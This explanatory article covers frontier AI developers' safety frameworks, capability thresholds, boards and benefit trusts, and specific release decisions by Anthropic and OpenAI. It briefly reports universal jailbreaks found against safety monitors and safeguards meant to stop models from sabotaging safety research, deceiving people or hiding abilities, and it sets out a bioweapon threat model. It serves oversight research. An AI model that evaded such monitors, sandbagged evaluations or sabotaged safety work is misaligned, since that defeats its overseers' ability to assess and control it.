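# Internal risk governance at frontier AI developers: capability thresholds, risk officers and benefit trusts

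## What internal risk governance is and why AI developers adopted it

In the AI industry, internal risk governance is the set of rules, offices and ownership arrangements a company uses to decide whether a model it has built is too dangerous to train further or release. It matters most at frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Employees run the tests, an officer or a committee reviews the results, the chief executive decides, and an elected board of directors oversees the chief executive.

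Internal risk governance exists because the people who know most about a new model's dangers work for the company that profits from releasing it. Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, told TIME in May 2024 that having the best model on the market early brings a clear economic advantage, while more time for testing gives researchers more confidence that a launch would be safe. He said the two are "at least theoretically in tension". Outsiders are badly placed to resolve this tension. In the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release on company safety pledges, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto said that the public and government leaders lack the visibility to assess the risks of frontier models.

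Frontier AI had no regulator that could block the release of an unsafe model, as an aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft, and until 2025 no law limited how dangerous a released model could be. Companies therefore had to write any firm limits themselves. Seven US companies gave the White House a list of safety pledges in July 2023, but these were voluntary and were made "in the absence of nationwide laws that regulate AI", according to *AI Firms Agree to Voluntary Guidelines*.

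### One imaginary model, from test to board

Suppose a developer is midway through training a new model. Its rulebook combines OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which took effect three months before OpenAI's framework. Both companies have since rewritten their rules, OpenAI in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the early versions are unusually clear about who does what.

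Testing begins before training is finished. In 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in training methods. OpenAI planned to test versions of the model without safeguards, tuned for the particular misuse in question. Testing an unprotected model makes sense because the model could be stolen, and Anthropic estimated that a thief with the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) could almost certainly remove its safety training for under 1% of the original training cost.

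Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help people develop a dangerous biological agent. One group of undergraduates with some biology coursework uses a search engine to try to write instructions for developing the agent, and another group uses both the search engine and the model. The students with the model do far better. OpenAI sketched a test of this kind in 2023.

Next the testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which a model needs specified safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 scale had four levels: low, medium, high and critical. A model counted as high if it would let anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a biological threat. OpenAI scored each model both without safeguards and with them. It could release a model only if the score with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that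 score was high or lower. So the company can keep training the imaginary model, which scores high, but cannot release it until filters and other protections lower its score to medium. The company must also strengthen its security, because filters offer no protection if someone steals the model.

Anthropic also had to account for models becoming dangerous between tests. It designed its tests to trigger at roughly one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Effective compute could grow at most fourfold between tests, so a model that fell just short of triggering one test should trigger the next while still about a third below the dangerous level. This works only if the testers have estimated that level correctly, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

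The testers' report now goes to the people who make a recommendation. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee that reviews test results and advises leadership. At Anthropic the nearest equivalent is the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive responsible for carrying out the policy. The policy's first version also required this officer to report to the board every quarter. In the imaginary company, the committee accepts the high rating and recommends filters on biology questions, tighter control over access to the weights, and a delay until both are working. OpenAI asked its committee to keep such measures as targeted and undisruptive as safety allowed, and to treat a pause as a last resort.

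OpenAI made the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the default decision-maker on everything in the framework. Leadership can also act without the committee's participation, so the committee cannot block a release or delay one by declining to meet. The board of directors receives the documents automatically, and the chief executive's decision stands unless the board reverses it, in which case the board may order a different one.

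OpenAI worked through two examples in 2023, one about persuasion and one about cyberattacks. In both, the chief executive or the leadership team agrees with the committee, and the board lets the decision stand. Neither example shows what happens when the committee wants to wait and the chief executive wants to ship, which is the case that would be most useful to see. Both include a check by an outside auditor, if the company can find a qualified one.

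The last check is whoever elects the board, since they can replace directors who approve a reckless release. This remedy is slow. At Anthropic, for instance, an independent trust elects most of the directors, but as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. It would have to change the board and wait for the new directors to act, and by then the model might have been on sale for weeks.

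Anthropic also planned for cases where it discovered a model's capabilities too late. If a model had already passed the next danger level during training, staff were to lock down its weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of information security would meet with others to decide whether to delete them. If the company found that a model on sale was more capable than the tests had shown, it would stop supplying new customers while it looked for serious risks among existing customers.

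Apart from the auditor and the electors, everyone who handles the case before it reaches the board works for the company. OpenAI's leadership also appointed the committee that advised it. The process therefore depends heavily on the board and the people its members answer to.

### What directors owe, and to whom

A company's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive, who runs the company day to day and hires and manages everyone else. In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its stockholders, and stockholders can sue directors who breach it. Companies often pay directors partly in shares, which ties the directors' own money to the share price. When Anthropic described its governance in 2023, it noted a long debate over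 whether directors may put the general public ahead of stockholders. Without taking a side, it observed that, in practice, all the main mechanisms of accountability push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if Twitter's directors had believed that Musk was the wrong person to police a public square, his offer was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth that refusing it would have breached their fiduciary duties. Delaying an AI model is easier to justify than refusing a takeover, since directors can argue that a disaster would hurt stockholders too. But directors still face pressure to release the model, and that pressure grows as the delay gets more expensive.

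A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware public benefit corporations. The purpose in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Israel told TIME that, in practice, the public benefit structure makes it harder for stockholders to sue directors who put safety ahead of profit.

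The protection works in one direction only. Israel knew of no way for the public to sue a board that neglected its public purpose, and he called the legal form "a flexibility, not a mandate". That seems to conflict with the word "must" in the definition, which The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) also uses, but both can be true because directors have a duty to balance that the people it is meant to benefit cannot enforce in court. There is also little experience to go on, since the public benefit corporations already listed, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic was about to become the most valuable company of this type.

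Anthropic thought the legal form insufficient because it lets directors consider the public but gives them no reason to fear the public's displeasure. It therefore used share classes to change who elects the directors. An ordinary share carries both a claim on the company's profits and a vote, but a company can separate the two by issuing classes of shares with different rights. In October 2026, Anthropic applied to sell stock to the public with its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), under a plan with five share classes.

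Public investors buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that all the Class A shares together have 49.9% of the vote on general shareholder matters, and a single Class F share has the other 50.1%. Founder LLC, which belongs to Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds the Class F share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, holds the single Class T share, which carries the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. Neither special share gives its holder any claim on profits. The other two classes, for employees and strategic business partners, carry few votes or none. An investor who bought every Class A share would still lose any general vote in which the founders voted together against them, and would have no say over the directors the Trust elects.

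### The first frameworks and the reasons for them

Anthropic published the first safety framework on 19 September 2023, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* presented it together with details of the Trust. The company credited the underlying idea to the safety researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a nonprofit, now called METR, that tests models for dangerous abilities. It loosely based the framework's structure on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter laboratory precautions for more dangerous pathogens. The company's central promise was to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to make them safe.

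In announcing the policy, Anthropic (2023) gave as its first reason the risk of catastrophe, meaning thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage directly caused by an AI model. It also hoped for a "race to the top", in which competition pushes companies to solve the safety problems of their current models because they may not build the next ones until they do. This works only if rivals accept the same condition, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* cites as a motive for publishing the wish that all frontier developers adopt such policies. In addressing customers, the company compared its policy to the pre-market testing of cars and aircraft. The comparison is somewhat generous, since an aircraft maker also has to satisfy an outside authority.

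Anthropic justified the Trust with an argument from economics. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who has no part in a transaction, such as pollution. Customers and suppliers can protect themselves by bargaining over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. Ordinary corporate governance therefore serves the public worse as externalities grow. Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before and thought law and social norms had not caught up.

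OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with its Preparedness Framework. The company said it adopted the framework because research on catastrophic risks from AI had fallen far short of what was needed. It also noted that some protections, such as hardened security, take a long time to build, so a company has to forecast dangerous abilities before they appear.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote that the risks it addressed were beyond the capabilities of existing models, and that they wanted to be ready in time. They called the framework exploratory and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. They warned that safeguards might slow innovation and narrow access to AI, and they wanted any response to a dangerous capability to take account of the overall balance of benefits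 and risks. This is a looser commitment than Anthropic's promise to pause. Still, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found that all three policies covered biological weapons, cyberattacks, and models that can copy themselves or automate AI research.

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments secured a similar promise from sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Under the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and to explain how it would stay below them. If no safeguard could keep a model below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy it at all. Signatories also had to assign internal roles and responsibilities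 for meeting these commitments, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The list later grew to 20 organisations, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

The commitments were voluntary, and a company could change its approach as long as it explained the change publicly. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, welcomed the commitments in the UK Government's press release but said that regulation would obviously have to accompany them. That same month, former OpenAI directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley wrote in The Economist, in a passage that TIME quotes, that such self-regulation would prove unenforceable without external oversight, even if it was well intentioned.

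According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, eleven companies adopted frameworks after Anthropic did, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later built on them. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. Most of these developers could have improved their frameworks a great deal by copying their peers, since a company that adopted the best practices already in use among them would have scored 54%, three times the median.

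## Capability thresholds and the safeguards they trigger

A capability threshold is the "if" part of an if-then commitment. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea the year before, described the general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024): if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have risk mitigations Y in place, and it will delay release or further development if the mitigations need more time. The commitment requires little of the developer until a model gets near X. Karnofsky thought this made it an appealing compromise between people who expect dangerous models soon and people who expect them much later or never, since the second group should expect it to require little beyond testing.

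A complete promise of this kind consists of a threat, a capability level, a test, a required safeguard and a deadline. In Karnofsky's main example, the threat is that a model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons, so that many more people could make them. The capability level, which he calls a tripwire, is the ability to give a malicious person enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The test is whatever the developer uses to determine whether a model is at or near the tripwire. If it is, the developer must offer the model only in ways that would reliably prevent a determined person from getting such advice, and store its weights where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them.

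In this example, the safeguards are due when a model reaches the capability, rather than on a fixed date. A developer that cannot provide them should not release a model with the capability, or even store it, because poorly protected weights can be stolen before release. In practice, the developer would probably have to stop training earlier, at the first signs that the model was close to the tripwire.

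If a company promises safeguards at a capability threshold but sets no test for reaching it, nobody knows when the safeguards are due. If it sets no deadline, it can sell the model while it works on them. Karnofsky found a different gap in Google DeepMind's first framework, which listed dangerous capability levels and a range of possible mitigations but left the company to decide case by case which mitigations applied to which level.

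### The thresholds now in force

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. By early November, the company was considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April.

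OpenAI's position is less settled. The latest full version of its *Preparedness Framework* appears to be Version 2, from April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). In May 2026 the company still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). It began to rewrite the framework that August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still using the framework's Critical threshold to classify a new model.

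The table gives each threshold in plain words, with the response the developer has set for itself. A misaligned AI system has goals that conflict with what its developers intended. CB-1 and CB-2 are Anthropic's abbreviations for its two weapons thresholds.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Keep protections at least as strong as its current "ASL-3" set: filters, access controls for trusted users, constant searches for ways around the filters, and security controls |
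| Anthropic: novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2) | Replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need in order to design and use a new weapon, with consequences comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections of at least that strength to more kinds of use, and advise policymakers on detecting and answering the likeliest threats |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely | Describe the models' abilities and tendencies, the company's monitoring and the overall risk in its risk reports |
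| Anthropic: automated AI research | Replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Complete ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test models for misalignment, improve its own search for flaws, and publish externally reviewed risk reports |
| OpenAI: High | Amplify existing routes to severe harm | Have sufficient safeguards before release |
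| OpenAI: Critical | Open new routes to severe harm; in cybersecurity, find unknown flaws and ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Have sufficient safeguards during development as well |
| Google DeepMind: Critical Capability Levels | Reach a level, which the company defines separately for each type of risk, at which the model may cause severe harm without further mitigations | Apply security and deployment mitigations, starting before the model reaches the level |

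OpenAI applies its two levels, High and Critical, to three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Its deadlines are the clearest in the table because High places a condition on release and Critical adds one on development.

For each threshold, Anthropic publishes a plan for itself, shown in the table, and more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. The difference is small for known weapons, because Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. It is large at the automated research threshold, where Anthropic recommends that a developer be able to make a strong case that even malicious employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably need controls that bind everyone, including the chief executive, and security at roughly the fourth level of a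 scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic's own plan for this threshold consists of research projects, logs, tests and reports.

Anthropic promises to delay a model at the automated research threshold if the company clearly leads all competitors, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show it has contained catastrophic risk. In a close race against careless rivals, Anthropic would have work to do after crossing the threshold but has not promised to delay. It reasons that if only careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would strongly consider a pause in other situations too.

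Google DeepMind staff look for early warnings that a model is approaching a critical capability level, then explicitly decide whether the risk is acceptable (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 the company added a second kind of threshold in some areas, called Tracked Capability Levels. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed this addition and a tougher security standard, but called the new governance section thin and found that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. METR lists capability thresholds as a common element of twelve published frameworks, including those of Meta and xAI.

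### Deriving a threshold from tolerable harm

All these thresholds describe abilities, whereas a risk threshold is the amount of harm people are prepared to accept. With some arithmetic, a developer can turn a risk threshold into a capability threshold. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that ten groups a year try to make a certain weapon. Each group has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and a success would kill 10,000 people. Expected deaths are 10 × 0.001 × 10,000, or 100 a year. A new model without safeguards raises each group's chance to 3 in 1,000, so expected deaths rise to 300 and the model adds 200. In general:

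added harm = attempts per year × (chance with the model − chance without it) × harm per success

Suppose the company, or better a government, decides that a model may add at most 50 expected deaths a year. Ten successful attempts at 10,000 deaths each would kill 100,000 people, so the model may raise the chance of success by at most 50 in 100,000, or 0.5 in 1,000. This puts the capability threshold at 1.5 in 1,000. The new model is well over the threshold and adds 200 expected deaths, but the company can still release it if safeguards remove at least three-quarters of them, leaving 50. If a later model raises the chance to 10 in 1,000, it adds 900 expected deaths, and the safeguards must remove about 94% of them. Filters that were adequate for one model can therefore be inadequate for the next, even if they work just as well.

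Access to the model may also change the number of attempts. If it encouraged twenty groups to try instead of ten, expected deaths would double to 200 even if the model gave them no real help. That is already twice the tolerable increase, and a test of the model's knowledge of biology would not reveal it.

The weakness of this method is that its inputs are hard to estimate. People try to make such weapons in secret, so an estimate of ten attempts a year could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. With a hundred attempts, the tolerable increase in the chance of success falls from 0.0005 to 0.00005, and with one attempt it rises to 0.005. A developer can at least test what a model can do, which is a good practical reason to define thresholds by capability.

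But someone still has to decide how much harm is tolerable, and in a capability threshold that decision is implicit in words such as "significantly". For known weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer argue strongly that its models will not make individuals and small teams "significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm". This is a risk threshold without a number. Anthropic's risk reports must also assess the risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. That, too, requires a view about tolerable harm, for which the company gives no figure.

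### Why tests need a margin

Testing takes time, and models keep improving between tests. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and a developer tests every six. Capability then grows by a factor of about 2.8 (2^1.5) between tests, so a model at 40% of the dangerous level at one test could have a successor beyond that level before the next. To be safe, the developer has to act when a model reaches about 35% of the dangerous level.

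Safeguards also take time to build. If they take three months, the margin has to cover nine months, in which capability grows about 4.8-fold, so the developer has to act at 21% of the threshold. If testers also elicit only two-thirds of what the model can do, the developer should act at a measured 14%. These calculations assume that testers can measure capability on a scale where doubling is meaningful, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, rather than a multiple-choice exam, where a score of 60% cannot double.

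Karnofsky recommends a buffer of this kind in the Carnegie Endowment primer, so that safeguards take effect when the tripwire looks near. Anthropic's first policy set the buffer at a factor of six in effective compute. At the hypothetical growth rate above, a sixfold margin in capability would last a little over ten months, enough for a six-month interval and some time to build safeguards.

In its 2024 review, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the fixed sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict it with any confidence, and that it had used observation and rough forecasts instead. It then replaced the number with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect results. In the same revision, it lengthened the interval for improvements made after a model's main training from three months to six, because the shorter interval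 had pushed teams into frequent tests instead of thorough ones. Both changes are understandable, but a longer interval calls for a larger margin, and Anthropic removed the only figure it could have used to check whether it had one. It still requires new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which gives some protection if growth is fast.

Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. When it releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already assessed, it must also analyse that model separately. It must do the same within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

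Choosing a margin is hardest for automated AI research, because the capability itself shortens the doubling time on which the margin depends. Anthropic allows for this by treating the threshold as met if it either observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress. Expectations matter because, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the research behind a model is already over by the time its test scores show faster progress. Under this provision, Anthropic declared the threshold met in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A forecast gives earlier warning than a measurement but is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from passing on the company's forecasts for future models.

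### Ruling a capability out

A model that fails every test for a dangerous ability may still have it. For example, a model that succeeds at a difficult laboratory-planning task 14% of the time would still fail 20 attempts in a row about one time in twenty, so 20 failures rule out a success rate that high with only about 95% confidence. To rule out the success rate of 1.5 in 1,000 from the weapons example with the same confidence, testers would need about 2,000 attempts, all of them failures. Nobody should run that test, because each attempt would have to be a real attempt to make a weapon.

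Testers therefore use substitutes. In the Carnegie Endowment primer, Karnofsky starts from an ideal experiment in which determined people without expertise try to make and release a weapon, some with the model's help and some without. In the nearest safe version, people do similar laboratory work on a harmless organism, which is slow and expensive. A human expert can also play the part of a future model in a chat with the participants. This shows which steps people most need help with, and testers can draw questions for automated tests from the transcripts. The cheapest tests ask a model questions about chemistry or biology, and these were the most common in 2024.

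A cheap test is informative mainly when the model does badly. A model that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to coach a beginner through making a weapon, but one that answers them well may still be unable to, because the questions are much easier than the real task. As models improve, they pass more of the cheap tests, and testers have to either run the expensive ones or rely on judgement.

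Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could release a model with its ordinary protections only if it showed that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The absence of evidence that the model had crossed a threshold was not enough. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its AI research threshold was becoming more difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It judged that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but also published a report on that model's potential for sabotage, as it had promised to do for every later model clearly more capable than the one it released before.

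Poor results can also come from poor testing. A model may do much better with different prompts, further training or more tools, so Karnofsky wants experienced researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they can. Anthropic found in its 2024 review that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers, but it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low. Testers can overestimate a model too, if they mistake memorised answers to similar problems for skill.

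One response to these difficulties is to require some safeguards for every frontier model, whatever the tests show. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's aspiration was for this documentation to amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence of the kind that aviation and nuclear engineers use. By November 2026, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it could go to customers.

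Anthropic adopted a simpler rule of the same type. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. No tester has to decide whether the rule applies, but it delays harmless models as long as dangerous ones, which is the problem that if-then commitments were meant to avoid. This may be why the period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended in the same announcement.

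### The objection that thresholds are vague

If students with a model completed 30% more steps of a laboratory procedure in a trial than students without it, two honest testers could disagree about whether the model had "significantly" helped them. Anthropic's definition of the known-weapons threshold would not resolve that disagreement. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment and mitigation may be very different from another's.

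The required safeguards can be just as vague. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged version 2 clearly better than its predecessor but argued that it was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally did not specify how much assurance its safeguards should provide. In the weapons example above, one model needed safeguards that removed 75% of the added harm and another needed 94%. A company that promises only "sufficient" safeguards could defend either figure for either model.

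The vagueness matters more because the company that interprets the words also pays for the safeguards. OpenAI's new monitoring, for instance, adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin. A cost of that size can affect how even an honest company reads a borderline result.

Developers reply that precise definitions go out of date. When Anthropic stopped specifying its tests in advance in 2024, it argued that fixed tests could miss new dangers or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. It now also considers fixed lists of safeguards too rigid for future models. Anthropic's first policy provides some evidence for this view. It called for stronger protections if a model could survive and copy itself without human help. A year later the company decided that the level of ability it had chosen did not justify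 those protections, and turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further tests. If Anthropic had been unable to revise the rule, it might have spent a great deal on protections it no longer thought necessary.

The threshold for AI research has been even harder to define. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" referred to progress in AI capabilities, because readers could have taken it to mean researchers' productivity. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools doubled the speed of research while an unrelated shortage halved it, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Anthropic wanted the threshold to catch the start of a process in which AI progress keeps accelerating. That reason is reasonable, but the decision also makes the threshold harder to reach, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether Anthropic was correcting the definition or loosening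 it for its own convenience.

The developers' reply is a better defence of flexible tests than of vague standards. Tests age quickly because models change, but the amount of harm people will tolerate does not change with every new model. A developer could leave its choice of tests open and still commit in advance to how confident it must be before a release. Anthropic offers no detailed definition of "significantly", although it has made several of its other terms quite precise. A "well-resourced" team of weapon-makers might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise have to recruit means hundreds, and "competitive" cost means within a factor of five. Anthropic also explains what it means to double the rate of progress. If a normal year brings a threefold increase in computing power and a threefold improvement in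 algorithms, or ninefold progress overall, then a year at double the rate brings 81-fold progress, the same as two normal years. These details are all likely to date more slowly than a test.

Applying a numerical threshold still requires judgement. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR, which saw the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the threshold was a number, METR could say exactly where it disagreed.

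OpenAI has since proposed shared industry thresholds that a developer could pass only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, suggested setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. They consider it the closest thing to a model's IQ. Perplexity is precise and would let outsiders compare companies on one scale. But it measures general ability, and two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how much they help someone make a weapon. OpenAI therefore wants to use other evaluations alongside it, and to start with a threshold that focuses on how reliably people can still monitor what a model is doing.

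## Threshold decisions on released models

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections, which are stricter than the ASL-2 protections it had used for all its earlier models. The company had not yet determined whether Opus 4's abilities in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons required the change, according to its *Activating ASL-3 protections*. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had not needed ASL-3, but that the company thought a near-future model might and had started to prepare.

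Anthropic called the step proactive. That description is slightly generous, because the company's policy already required the protections for any model it had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold.

The protections against misuse included classifiers, separate AI systems that read prompts and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic meant them to stop long, step-by-step help, not single well-known facts such as the formula for sarin. It also paid outsiders to look for universal jailbreaks, which are methods of getting past the safeguards on many prohibited requests at once. Anthropic exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions.

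The other part dealt with theft, with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access to the weights, and Anthropic began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. This limit works because the weights are so large. In a hypothetical case where they filled one terabyte and only ten gigabytes a day could leave, a thief already inside the system would need 100 days to copy them, and the security team would have that long to notice. Anthropic designed the controls mainly against sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers, and said its defences against insiders still needed work.

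### OpenAI's precautions in biology

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks with tools such as a computer terminal. The company treated it as High in biology and chemistry, while saying in the system card, *ChatGPT agent*, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

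*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an outside analysis, found that ChatGPT Agent performed much like o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on the company's tests for dangerous abilities. But OpenAI's argument for releasing it was different. The company had previously been able to argue that its models lacked dangerous abilities, and the analysis noted that it was now relying on its safeguards for the first time. By OpenAI's own reasoning, a weak filter could now make a release unsafe, which had not been true before.

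The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution needed to reduce risk. OpenAI made the same decision for GPT-5 in August 2025, explaining it in almost the same words in the system card *GPT-5*, and also applied the High treatment to the coding models that followed.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the first High in cybersecurity

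OpenAI was slower to use the High label in cybersecurity. It judged that three successive coding models fell short: GPT-5-Codex, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex. Around the time of the last of these, OpenAI said in *Strengthening cyber resilience* that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. It applied the label to the next one, GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026, but again as a precaution.

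OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the reasoning in unusual detail. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, running an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid detection. It chose one benchmark to test each skill.

- In professional capture-the-flag contests, where the model has to break into a system to retrieve a hidden string, GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex.
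- On CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model exploits real flaws in web applications, it scored 90%, against 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- On OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated networks to attack, it completed 12 of 15 scenarios, against 8 for GPT-5.2-Codex. One success in 16 tries counted as completing a scenario.

The Cyber Range result was a clear advance, but the CVE-Bench result was not. CVE-Bench is meant to measure consistency, and OpenAI had ruled out High for GPT-5.2-Codex because that model lacked it. OpenAI ran each of the 34 challenges three times, so the gap between 87% and 90% is about three attempts out of 102. If the threshold lay in that gap, chance could have put either model on the other side of it.

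OpenAI regarded success on all three benchmarks as necessary but not sufficient for High, because none included a well-defended target. Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it solved none of the challenges in a harder test of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI therefore wrote only that it could not rule High out. Sam Altman was less careful on X, where he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

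The safeguards were training to refuse harmful requests, a monitor that could block answers, penalties for suspicious accounts, and identity checks for people who often used the riskier abilities. Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the monitor and found six complete ones. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built one in about ten hours, and with up to 200 tries per request it worked on 78% of a set of prohibited requests. OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks did not justify delaying the release, because someone who got past the monitor would still face the other layers. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed that the safeguards were sufficient. That judgment may well have been right, but the card gives no threshold for how many jailbreaks would have been too many.

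### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

Within days of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own Preparedness Framework (Fortune, 2026). The framework called for safeguards to stop models rated High in cybersecurity from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities, and the group said OpenAI had released the model without them. The group also alleged a breach of SB 53, a California law that, among other things, forbids developers to mislead the public about their compliance.

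OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was ambiguous. According to a note in the system card, which OpenAI cited, the framework was meant to require these safeguards for a model used inside the company only if the model combines High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without a person. OpenAI said it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the autonomy that a serious internal incident would require.

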